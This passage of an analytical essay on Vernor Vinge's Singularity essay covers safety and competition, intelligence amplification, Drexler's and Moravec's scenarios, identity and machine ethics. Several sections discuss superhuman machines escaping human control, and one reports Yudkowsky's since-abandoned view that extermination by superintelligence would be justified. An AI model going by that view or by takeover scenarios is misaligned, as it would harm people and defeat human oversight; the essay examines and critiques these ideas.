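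These results count against the simplest form of Vinge's claim. A machine that ignores its user's intentions is a poor product, so some of the work that makes a system safer also makes it more valuable. But the models of 2022 were far from superhuman, and much of this training taught them to follow instructions. Vinge meant rules strict enough to make a mind safe even when it far surpasses its makers. Nobody has shown that such rules exist, so nobody knows how much they would handicap a machine.

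In 2026 the effects of safety work are easier to see in delayed releases and reassigned staff than in test scores. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new leading models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and that some launches have slipped. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. A careful company could build a model as capable as its rival's and still lose customers by building it later. Vinge's conclusion about competition could therefore hold even if he was wrong that strict rules would make a machine less capable.

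Amodei thinks that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. He accepts that commercial pressure can also lower standards. His evidence is his own experience as the head of a company that benefits from the story, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled staff are scarce and many of them care about safety.

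Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. If the best practice is still inadequate, as he believes, the influence doesn't justify encouraging the race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can also set an example, though a weaker one. Their disagreement therefore depends on how safe the best current methods are.

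Liability would influence what buyers and developers prefer by making careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep it but think it is not enough by itself. One reason is that no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters.

VandeHei and Allen report that two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. The founders warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", which is close to Vinge's worry about strong superhumanity. Their proposal could work only if every serious competitor accepted less capable AI, which Vinge thought competition would never allow.

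### Intelligence amplification as a way to steer

Vinge calls the Singularity inevitable but adds that "we are the initiators". The two ideas are compatible because competition might guarantee that someone creates a superhuman mind without determining which kind comes first. People with amplified intelligence might be better for the rest of humanity to live with than machines that were never human.

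Vinge supports his view that this route would also be easier with two precedents from biology. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to simpler systems of growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis argued that cooperation between organisms drives evolution. Neither is much evidence about computers, because they show only that something new can grow out of something old, not that it will do so sooner than engineers can build it from nothing.

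Vinge wanted people to see research on networks and interfaces as being as profound, and potentially as wild, as AI research, though he did not want AI to get less money. Several of his projects divide the work between a person and a machine. One uses hill-climbing, in which a program keeps making small changes that improve its answer. Such a program can get stuck on an answer that no small change improves, even when a much better one is nearby. Vinge suggested displays that would let a person see the range of possible answers and use intuition to guide the search. He also thought that decision support systems were too much like oracles, and that users should guide the program as much as it informs them.

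Another project Vinge proposed was to let people use computers and networks away from a desk. He expected commercial demand to bring this about, as it has with smartphones. He thought "groupware", software for teams, might keep meetings on topic and separate members' expertise from their egos, but warned that in politics it would strengthen whoever made its rules. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". It has since connected billions of people, but the superhuman abilities that have appeared so far are those of programs trained largely on what those people wrote.

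The last group joins nerves to electronics, beginning with artificial limbs. Vinge thought a link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help people who could not speak after a stroke. That is about 12 characters per second, close to the speed of speech. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still, so he suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures and seeing how their brains grew, though he expected no success in the first years.

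### The mixed chess teams

Vinge's proposal to allow teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments has had the clearest test. By 1993 programs could beat almost all human players, and he asked how a person might use that power to play even better. Admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI research, and he thought admitting mixed teams might do the same for research on intelligence amplification.

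Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, tried the idea in 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him. He describes the results in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a computer during a match in León, Spain, and tied 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov lost much of his advantage because both men could rely on a machine for exact calculation.

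In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. They were very good at directing the programs and comparing the moves the programs suggested. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines had mattered more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

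This was roughly what Vinge had hoped for, but the advantage did not last. A person helps a chess program by correcting its mistakes and hurts it by overruling it when it is right. Suppose the person corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly changes one in 100 of its good moves. If the program finds the best move 90 times in 100, the team finds it about 94 times. If the program improves to 99 times in 100, the same person, playing no worse than before, lowers the team's result to about 98.5.

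Chess programs have improved in this way, and the best are now far stronger than any human. Correspondence chess players, who have days per move and may use any program, still team up with programs as Vinge proposed. At the highest level nearly all their games are draws, which makes it hard to tell whether the people add anything.

Chess puts people at an unusual disadvantage, because the rules define winning and people don't have to help the machine decide what to aim for. A human partner may have more to contribute where the aim is in dispute. But the history of chess still suggests a weakness in steering by amplification. In a team, the computer keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't, so the partnership may be only a stage on the way to a machine that works alone. The brain links and biological improvements on Vinge's list might avoid this by raising the person's ability, but they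 have progressed much more slowly than software.

### The sinister elite

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a clearly safer path, but he ended up sure only that people should consider his proposals and that they might provide more options. Some of the proposals looked frightening in themselves.

An informal reviewer pointed out to Vinge that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". How sinister it would be depends on how quickly others could catch up, as billions of people did with smartphones, which were expensive at first. But if the first amplified people used their new intelligence mainly to amplify themselves further, their lead could grow even as the original technology became cheap. General Pederson in "Bookworm, Run!" had a similar fear.

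Vinge attributed the danger to millions of years of evolution, which have left people inclined to see competition "in a deadly light". He thought much of this deadliness might no longer be necessary, because losers in the modern world can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. An amplified person would keep the old instincts and have far more power to act on them. A mind built from scratch might be much gentler than an amplified human one, which would have "a kernel based on fang and talon".

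If the Internet and all of humanity together became a superhuman intelligence, there would be no elite, but Vinge notes that people could see this as a nightmare too. He cites Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which the people of Earth have merged into a single mind.

Vinge's comparison between amplified people and new machines favours the machines less than it seems to. People evolved affection and a sense of fairness as well as violent instincts, and they have long experience of judging one another's characters. A machine would lack the violent instincts only if its makers left them out, and today's language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of rivalry and deceit. Vinge also argued that human competitiveness makes the Singularity impossible to prevent. By that reasoning, the people building the machines would tend to choose a more powerful one over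 a gentler one.

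## Extinction and other fates for humans

Vinge argued that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are far cleverer than rabbits and closely related to us, yet they have no more say in what people do. If the comparison holds, being nearly as intelligent as the machine would not help us much.

Vinge's comparison of humans with robins suggests that a less intelligent creature can't force a more intelligent one to serve it, but the more intelligent one might still want to. Parents spend years serving babies who understand almost nothing. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) cites self-sacrificing mothers and the worker castes of social insects as willing servants produced by evolution, and argues that engineers could likewise build robots that enjoy serving. Vinge also needs a further argument to show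 that independent machines would be dangerous, since humans are nobody's tools and most robins live near them unharmed.

### Governments without citizens

Vinge asks how bad the Post-Human era could be if nobody can prevent or confine the Singularity, and answers "pretty bad". The first possibility he names is the physical extinction of the human race. He doesn't explain how it would happen, but he cites Eric Drexler's remark that, given all that nanotechnology can do, governments might simply decide they no longer need citizens.

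Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that states have needed people because human labour was the foundation of their power. He writes that most people are "workers, larval workers, or worker-rearers", where the larval workers are children. Nanotechnology could take over making and moving goods, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state with both could discard anyone, or in principle everyone, and still prosper.

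Drexler thought the outcome would depend on the kind of state. A democracy would no longer need people as bureaucrats or taxpayers, and people might welcome that. A totalitarian state exists to exploit people, and such states killed millions of their citizens in the twentieth century even though killing was expensive and they still needed workers. Drexler thought they might eliminate their people once killing was cheap and workers were unnecessary. He found "some consolation" in the thought that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably just kill them.

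This is a better argument for extinction than any in Vinge's essay, and it holds even if the machines do exactly what their owners want. Its weakness is that Drexler treats the two kinds of state as fixed. Governments have had to listen to voters partly because they needed the voters' taxes, work and military service, so a democracy that no longer needed these might not stay democratic.

### Minds kept for a single task

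Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He expected a Post-Human world to have many uses for "human equivalent automation", such as controlling independent devices or running the lower functions of a larger mind. He took the second idea from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a collection of simpler parts. Vinge writes that some of those parts would be very competent in a strongly superhuman mind.

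Vinge thought some of these human-level minds might only process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like but have a one-sided "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest things left to what we call human. Vinge found this idea worse than extinction, presumably because something like us would survive, but only as a component.

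Vinge gives little reason to think that a superhuman mind would build its parts this way. Signal processing, at least, doesn't need a mind, since there is plenty of it in the golden age he describes without superhuman minds, and no machine there wakes up. A designer who wanted efficiency would leave out whatever the job didn't use. But the most efficient design isn't always the easiest to make. Developers today often use a large general-purpose AI model for a small task because this is easier than writing a special program. If human-level minds became as easy to copy, someone might use them for trivial work too.

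Moravec recommends something very similar as a safety measure. In *The Age of Robots*, he sees little reason for qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because their makers can design them to like it. He describes companies run by machines that would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. Vinge's single-minded components might be just as content. If their condition is horrible, the condition of Moravec's machines may be too, and the main difference is that Moravec's machines serve humans.

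### What a superhuman mind would want

Vinge supports his fears by pointing to the different ways people treat animals. He admits that a machine is unlikely to repeat some of the cruder physical abuses, since it would have no use for meat or leather. But people also keep some animals as pets and protect others in reserves. Vinge says almost nothing about what a machine would want, so the comparison can't show which of our habits it would share.

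The comparison with how people treat animals works best for harm caused by indifference, which Vinge doesn't mention. People have wiped out many species without ill will, by clearing the forests the animals lived in. A powerful mind that wanted more land, energy or raw material, and didn't care about humans, might treat us the same way.

Whether a superintelligence would care about humans depends partly on its makers. If Nick Bostrom was right in 1998 that it will share its makers' values unless they make a serious mistake, the animal comparison is misleading. But the makers' values may be the problem, since the totalitarian state Drexler described could pass on its aims perfectly and still leave most people dead.

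A mistake might also look minor at the time. Suppose the makers of a superintelligence asked it for as much pleasure as possible and forgot to protect the people already alive. It might fill the universe with pleasure and leave none of those people in it. Bostrom's claim implies that such fates can be avoided, but they could still be likely.

Vinge looked for hope in the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he credited to I. J. Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of his friends didn't believe in it, and he conceded that the payoff was hard to describe. Someone who is kind to rabbits gives a superhuman machine no reason to be kind in return. Vinge suggested that if people could follow the rule, this might indicate how plausible such kindness is in our universe. Human behaviour would be weak evidence, though, because it would come from a single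 species with a very mixed record. The machines might have more reason to follow the rule among themselves, because a mind that expected to meet a still greater one would gain something if everyone followed it.

### Moravec's retired humanity

Moravec's paper in NASA's proceedings of the symposium described a much more comfortable future for humans. He imagined industry moving into the solar system and leaving the Earth as a nature preserve, subsidised from space. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", he wrote, while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

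The subsidy would come from the tax on automated companies that Moravec mentioned during the panel discussion. *The Age of Robots* explains why he thought people would need it. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people can still sell services to one another, but the money they spend on food and goods goes to the companies and doesn't come back as wages. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Moravec proposed returning the money as pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he suggests starting with the American Social Security system and retiring workers displaced by automation, the oldest first.

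Moravec's model for life without work was Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money do the work that robots would do. Citizens receive free health care, education and undemanding government jobs, and he thought most seemed content. The example counts somewhat against Drexler, because these states need little of their citizens' labour and support them anyway. But their rulers still depend on loyal officials and soldiers, whom robots might replace.

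Moravec's plan relied on only humans having the vote, which they would use mainly to protect their pensions. But robots would do the policing, so the vote would count only while the robots obeyed the result. The plan therefore depends on the laws Moravec wanted to build into every company's software, and Vinge thought competition would defeat safeguards of that kind.

### "Pigs in Cyberspace"

At his workshop on the second day of the symposium, Moravec described what might happen to people who weren't satisfied with retirement. He had written the text, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), for an earlier talk, and the futurist magazine Extropy printed it that month.

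Moravec begins with robots spreading through space. As unclaimed territory runs out, they compete by making better use of the matter they already have, until all activity is useful computation. He calls the result a cyberspace. Minds of many kinds live in it and trade their work for memory and computing time. Some design better hardware, and others act as agents or banks. Those that can't pay for their upkeep shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

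A human could join them by replacing a failing brain, piece by piece, with electronics that did the same job. Moravec thought such a person would still need at least a simulated body, because people who float in a dark, silent tank for twelve hours begin to hallucinate. A chess program doesn't need one because it works with a compact mathematical description of the game, which leaves out the wooden pieces and the staring opponent.

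Moravec estimates that a human brain would fit into less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, but that simulating a body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much. The simulated person would also have to turn everything in cyberspace into something familiar, seeing other programs as animals or demons and accounts as piles of coins. Moravec compares this to plodding along in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

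To keep up, the person could first replace the full simulation with a simpler program that supplied only the details anyone notices. The person could then save more by replacing some inner mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs. In the end, nothing would remain of the original body or its ways of thinking. Moravec writes that the resulting mind might be wonderful but "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

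Nobody kills anyone in this story, and each purchase makes sense to the person who makes it. A law against murder wouldn't prevent this outcome, which makes the story more disturbing than Drexler's in one respect. But the person has to economise only if they have no other income. By Moravec's own figures, the atoms of the solar system could store 10<sup>30</sup> cities of a million people each, complete with bodies and surroundings. Someone who owned a tiny share of that capacity could live on the rent and remain as inefficient as they liked, provided the other minds respected property.

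Marc Millis's notes on the discussion, in NASA's proceedings, suggest that Moravec's machines might not leave people much choice. In one scenario, the machines made a deal with humanity to take all the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and give people an "improved" simulated world in exchange. Moravec also suggested that pockets of humanity might survive in a universe run by machines, like the Muppets in their sketch "Pigs in Space".

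These survivors might be simulations. Moravec argues that if superhuman minds used a tiny part of their energy to recall the human past in detail, they would replay our history many times, so the present moment is "almost certainly" one of the replays. This fits badly with the rest of his argument. If competition is too fierce for a person to keep one simulated body, it is hard to see who would simulate everybody who ever lived. Moravec's claim requires the great minds to have enough spare resources for hobbies, so they could also keep some humans as they are.

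### Whether the machines would compete

Moravec's cyberspace depends on competition, and both the panel and his workshop audience questioned that premise. On the panel, Geoffrey Landis asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and factories could produce them. "Competing against each other", Moravec replied. Vinge pointed out that Moravec hadn't said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed that humans would be "out of the game". He expected the companies to compete at first for people's money, and later for territory in space, until dealing with humans was a tiny part of what they did.

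Myron Krueger asked why the companies would have to compete at all. Many companies already had such close ties that they were no longer pure rivals, he said, and computers lack the drive to reproduce. He suspected that they would just cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed them to compete. Moravec answered that the machines didn't need such a drive. If some companies expand faster than others, they will eventually hold most of the territory. This requires only some variation among the companies, which random numbers could supply.

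Moravec's answer is sound if independent companies exist and can grow at one another's expense. It fails if one system controls everything, or if all the companies can make and enforce an agreement. *The Age of Robots* recommends laws that split up any company that grows too large. Moravec meant these laws to protect humans from a single dominant machine, but they would also preserve the competition that, in "Pigs in Cyberspace", leaves no room for humans.

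Vinge thought the first successful robots would probably be competitive because their creators had a motive to make them so. But he added that competition can take very different forms. Bacteria exchange genetic material, so a successful trait can spread by sharing, and their competition doesn't look much like that of animals. This is a good reason to be wary of the essay's comparisons to animals.

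The workshop audience also doubted that minds that were beyond human understanding or practically immortal would keep an instinct for survival of the fittest. Moravec's reply to Krueger applies here too, because growth can decide the outcome without any such instinct. Someone else thought that a huge collective mind might become bureaucratic, as large committees do. That would limit the size of each mind, but smaller ones could still compete.

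The most interesting suggestion was that the machines might become addicted to pleasures they produced in themselves and so harm no one. A mind that can adjust its own feelings can easily satisfy them, and nobody at the workshop seems to have ruled this out. But any machines that resisted and kept expanding would soon matter more than the addicted ones, so humans would be safe only if every machine became addicted.

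### Stoker's question

Near the end of the panel, Landis asked how to overcome the barriers to new technology and get from where we are to where we want to be. After the others discussed research funding, Carol Stoker returned to the second half of the question. If people were going to build machines within fifty years that would put them out of business, she asked, "is that where we want to be?"

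Krueger, who expected people to invent tasks for themselves, said that the unhappiest people he had known were those with nothing they had to do. He also gave Vinge's reason for going on anyway, which was that there was a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go" and somebody else might get there first. Stoker said that they were heading for a collision. Krueger answered that people had already accepted, without much pain, that oxen were stronger and calculators were better at arithmetic. But Stoker was asking about machines that were better at everything, which would leave people no other abilities to fall back on.

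Moravec said that humans had evolved to live in tribes of about 200 and that much of the stress of modern life came from dealing with too many people. He suggested that if robots provided for them, people could live somewhat as hunter-gatherers had. Stoker doubted that hunter-gatherers had much free time, though Krueger and Landis thought some did. Stoker then asked about having infinite free time alongside machines that were more intelligent than people in every way. Moravec replied that the machines would become "part of the landscape", like all other technology.

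He had been less relaxed in "Pigs in Cyberspace", his paper for the same symposium. He admitted there that some people might find life on the preserve pointless if they spent it "staring stupidly" at their successors, who would describe ever more spectacular discoveries in baby talk. He proposed letting those people join the machines by moving their minds into computers, but wrote that those who did so and tried to keep up would eventually stop being human.

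## Immortality, merged minds and the limits of good and evil

Like Moravec, Vinge doubted that people could keep up with superhuman minds and stay who they were, even in the best future he could imagine. He writes that the Singularity is troubling both because humankind would lose its central place and because it contradicts "some of our most deeply held notions of being". He gives his reasons in the last part of the essay.

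### The best Vinge could ask for

Vinge imagines that people could shape the Singularity to fit their most extravagant hopes. Humans would then become their own successors, and their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice. The new minds would be kind to anyone who chose to stay unaltered. Knowledge would keep growing, unlike in Stent's golden age, and people could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

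For this last hope, Vinge cites *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, and a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, "Time Without End". Dyson worked out how life might continue forever in a universe that expands and cools. Living things would think more and more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer, so a finite store of energy could last through infinitely many thoughts. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. If that continues, Dyson's scheme fails, though lives could still be immensely long.

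Vinge suggests giving those who stay behind "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", so even in the best case ordinary people might be wrong about who was in charge. Moravec's retired humans were at least supposed to have a real vote. Vinge himself probably wouldn't have stayed behind. Earlier in the essay, he imagines a universe full of "benevolent gods" and adds that one of his wishes might be to become one.

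### A mind that stays the same size

Vinge then argues that a mind whose capacity never changes can't live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a loop of tape. To live longer, it has to grow. But once it has become great enough and looks back, he asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

Mathematics supports the first half of the dilemma, but only over a far longer time. A mind that fits into 10<sup>15</sup> bits, Moravec's upper estimate for a human brain, has a finite number of possible states, so if it lived forever it would have to repeat some of them. But the number of states has about 300 trillion digits, so Vinge's "few thousand years" must come from psychology, perhaps from the idea that habits harden until new experiences make no difference. Vinge was less strict in 1998, when he told Hanson's commentators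 that he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become "something greater".

Vinge illustrates the tape loop with Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967), which he calls the most chilling picture of it he has seen. One man chases another through space for revenge, and machines keep both alive while the chase goes on for thousands of years. The story is a poor test of Vinge's claim because the two men have little to think about except an old grievance and the inside of a ship. Someone with the same brain who lived in a changing city would keep meeting new people and ideas.

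The philosopher Bernard Williams described almost the same dilemma in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which Vinge doesn't cite. Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that her boredom was inevitable. People have reason to go on living because of what he calls categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, and a person with a fixed character would eventually run out of them. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, it isn't clear why the woman who first drank the elixir should care about the later woman who had them.

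Williams argues that an immortal person would run out of reasons to live, while Vinge's concern is that she would run out of mental capacity. A larger mind with the same desires might become as bored as Elina, so expanding the mind solves Williams's problem only if it also changes what the person wants.

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He argued that some pleasures use themselves up, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that you can, while others, like good food and music, stay enjoyable as long as you space them out. This is a good answer to Williams but not to Vinge, who objects that someone who repeated the same pleasures forever would be like a tape loop and hardly a person, even if they were happy.

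Vinge didn't conclude that people should die after a normal lifespan. In Hanson's discussion, Damien Broderick attacked the view that life is sweet only because it ends, and asked whether freedom likewise requires a class of slaves. Vinge agreed with him.

Forgetting might also prevent boredom, since a person who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again. But it would break the person's links with their earlier self, which is close to what Vinge feared from growth. Dyson had considered forgetting in his 1979 paper. He thought immortality hardly worth having if you had to erase every trace of your origins to make room for new experience, and he looked for a kind of memory whose capacity could grow forever, though very slowly.

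### A mind that keeps growing

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) draws a distinction that helps describe what a growing mind might lose. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier plan, while continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. Suppose a person always keeps 90% of the memories and aims they had a century before. The chain never breaks, but only about 35% of the original memories and aims survive after 1,000 years, and about 0.003% after 10,000.

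Parfit argued that these relations are what matter in survival, and that once we know how far they hold, there is no further fact about whether the later being is "really" the same person. On this view, Vinge's immortal never dies, but the original person has less and less reason to take a special interest in what happens to the later being. Parfit found the view consoling, partly because it made his own death seem less important.

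Vinge's growing mind needn't forget anything, however. He writes that it would be everything the original was, "but so much vastly more". A mind a million times larger that kept every old memory would still be fully connected to the original, though the original would be only a millionth of it. It might lose sympathy for its earlier self, but a person can want to grow even so, just as parents can want a child to outgrow them even if the child will one day find them dull.

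Another of Hanson's commentators, Alexander Chislenko, called this kind of change "death forward". He proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. Vinge's answer is similar. He had used Cairns-Smith and Margulis to argue that new life grows gradually out of old life, and he now applies the idea to a single person. In 1998 he said that he didn't object to becoming something much greater, but that immortality was no longer quite the goal it had once seemed.

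The second half of the dilemma is also a problem for the hopeful outcome, in which Vinge relied on the new minds' knowledge of their roots to make them just. If a great mind has little fellow-feeling with the human it once was, it will presumably have even less with other humans. People who stayed behind would then need protection other than sympathy.

### Selves that copy and merge

Vinge's second argument concerns the boundary between minds. He writes that ego and self-awareness have been the bedrock of hard-headed rationalism for centuries, and that AI researchers were already attacking the idea of self-awareness. He expected intelligence amplification to weaken the ego too. Strongly superhuman minds, those better than ours in kind, would probably communicate at many different speeds, some far faster than speech.

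If a whole mind takes up 10<sup>15</sup> bits, the time needed to send it to someone else depends on the speed of the link.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send a whole mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, written out as text | about 100 | about 320,000 years |
| Vinge's proposed link to the optic nerve | 1 million | about 32 years |
| Very fast computer network | 1 trillion | about 17 minutes |

People today can only describe their thoughts to one another. With the fastest links, they might transfer the memory or skill itself. Vinge asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem it is working on. For example, two engineers might become one mind for a week and then separate, each remembering doing all the work.

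Vinge suggests that such beings might tell self from other by the bandwidth of the connection. Parts that exchanged information very quickly would count as one self, with slow links as its boundary. Brain surgery gives this some support. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In later experiments, each half could respond to things only it had seen, although the patients mostly behaved like one person in daily life. But bandwidth can't be the whole test, because a computer that copies its files to another at high speed doesn't form one mind with it, and one mind might read all of another's thoughts while caring nothing for it.

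Distance would also keep some minds apart. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", printed in NASA's proceedings, Moravec pointed out that as minds speed up, fixed places seem farther away, because the minds do more thinking while a message travels. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to go halfway round the world, which a mind a million times faster than ours would experience as about 18 hours. Even with plenty of bandwidth, two such minds on opposite sides of the world couldn't hold a quick conversation, so they might stay separate.

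Moravec's audience in Ohio discussed whether the machines would remain individuals or merge into "one giant thought process", according to the notes in NASA's proceedings. Moravec thought that people would have to shed layers of sensory processing to compete, and that these layers are also what keep each of us an individual. Someone also asked whether murder would be the same if backup copies existed. The notes give no answer, but by ordinary moral thinking the killer has at least destroyed the part of the victim's life since the last backup, whether that is a day or ten years.

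Responsibility is a harder problem, because if a man commits a crime and then splits into two, it isn't obvious whom to punish. But the law already deals with companies that merge and divide. When two companies merge, the new one usually takes over the debts of both. Similar rules might work for minds, though minds, unlike companies, can experience being in prison.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge saw "just the glimmerings" of a suitable ethics in his idea about bandwidth and in I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, the principle that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

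Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it. In the essay's source note, he asks for help and says that people on the Internet had pointed him only to related writings, including G. Harry Stine's 1980 Analog article about getting along with extraterrestrials. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) still says that he can't find the reference. The wording is therefore his own paraphrase, and his memory is the only evidence he offers that the rule was Good's.

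Related writings concern "metalaw", a proposed law for dealings between different kinds of intelligent being. The American lawyer Andrew Haley presented it at a 1956 congress on space travel in Rome. Time magazine reported his warning that the golden rule may not work with "sapient beings different in kind". Freitas (1979) explains in *Xenology* that a human who treated aliens as humans like to be treated might destroy them. Haley proposed instead treating others as *they* wish to be treated.

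Haley's objection also applies to Good's rule. Suppose a superhuman mind would be delighted to be absorbed by a still greater one. Under Good's rule, it would absorb us, whereas Haley's rule would forbid this if we objected. But Haley's rule is too demanding. Freitas quotes S. W. Greenwood's complaint that it would require an Earthman to give an alien his vehicle, equipment and crew if the alien wanted them. A superhuman mind following it would have to do whatever humans asked, including harming other humans. A workable rule would probably have to combine Good's and Haley's, so that the stronger mind respects the weaker one's wishes within limits.

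Both rules also assume that you can distinguish yourself from others. If minds merge and separate freely, you need something like Vinge's bandwidth test to make that distinction before you can apply the Meta-Golden Rule.

### Whether the new era is beyond good and evil

Vinge concedes that, from another angle, his bright vision looks "a lot like the worst case scenario" he described earlier. Human-level minds may become parts of something larger in both, though in the worst case they exist only to serve a single function, while in the bright version people copy and merge pieces of themselves. The most obvious difference is consent, which Vinge doesn't mention. A person who joins a larger mind and can leave again is much better off than a mind built as a component. The difference shrinks, though, if a person can copy themselves to do one dull job forever and the copy remembers agreeing to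 it.

Vinge asks which of the two views is right and answers that the new era will be too strange for "the classical frame of good and evil". He says our usual moral thinking assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with slow connections between them. This seems to contradict an earlier part of the essay, where he says the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad" and wants people to make events "less inimical". If good and evil didn't apply to the new era, nobody could make it better or worse.

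The two statements are compatible if the old frame still applies to people with separate minds. That includes everyone alive today, and extinction would be bad for them whatever came afterwards. Only relations between merged minds would need new ideas. Vinge allows this reading, since he thinks there are "notions of ethics that would apply in such an era", and that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. But it makes his claim much weaker than it first sounds.

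Some moral ideas, including promises, punishment and fair shares, depend on people being separate and lasting. The badness of pain doesn't seem to, since pain would still hurt a mind formed by a merger an hour ago. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce, doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. In Vinge's future this might be less of a fault, and a utilitarian would have relatively little to revise. Parfit had drawn a related conclusion about ordinary people, that how benefits and burdens are divided between lives matters less if personal identity is less deep than we suppose.

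### The religious reading

Vinge ends the essay by agreeing with Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". By this definition, God need not be good or have created the world. The definition suits the essay because Vinge isn't sure whether to welcome the minds he predicts. He also describes his optimistic vision as an unending place where "we can truly know one another", which sounds much like the Christian heaven, though people don't have to deserve a place in it.

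Max More noticed the resemblance too, and wrote in 1998 that the Singularity includes "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". In the same discussion, the science fiction writer David Brin wrote that for most of history people sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, and the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s and for space colonies in the 1970s. He thought such dreams often went with contempt for existing society, which is often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

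Brin then said that he himself believed a singularity was very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people from them. This is a good reason to work for more wisdom, but not to expect it. Brin had been warning about just this kind of hopeful thinking.

David Brin was selective about the kind of transcendence he wanted. He disliked the idea, which he associated with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, that everyone will combine into one godlike being. In his novel *Earth* (1990), people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. If that is possible, minds could gain much of what Vinge expected from merging while remaining separate.

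Vinge applied Brin's point to himself. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denies such a bias is deceiving himself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's contribution was much closer to faith. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He argued that superintelligent minds would be better than humans at working out what is good, so if they exterminated you, it would be for reasons you would accept if you were as intelligent as they were. He later abandoned this view. He had also argued that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wanted to say "Yes, yes!" and distrusted the argument because it appealed to him so strongly. Many successful ideologies, he noted, have paired the same two claims whether or not they were true.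 He added that the claims are sometimes true.

The forecast's likeness to religion is a reason to be most careful about the parts people would most like to believe, such as living forever and being alive when the change comes. It doesn't show that Vinge is wrong, since people sometimes hope for things that then happen. Vinge also found the prospect of being alive for the change frightening. He remarked in 1998 that superhuman intelligence had been "a comforting goal" when people imagined it a million years away, but became unsettling once it might arrive soon.

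## How the essay spread in the 1990s

Introducing his online discussion of the Singularity in 1998, Hanson wrote that people interested in the future had already held thousands of conversations about it. Vinge had made his essay easy to pass on. He kept the copyright but added a notice letting anyone reproduce the essay for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it, including the notice. The essay had no figures or equations, so it lost nothing as plain text, the format that Usenet and most e-mail then used.

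### From microfiche to the web

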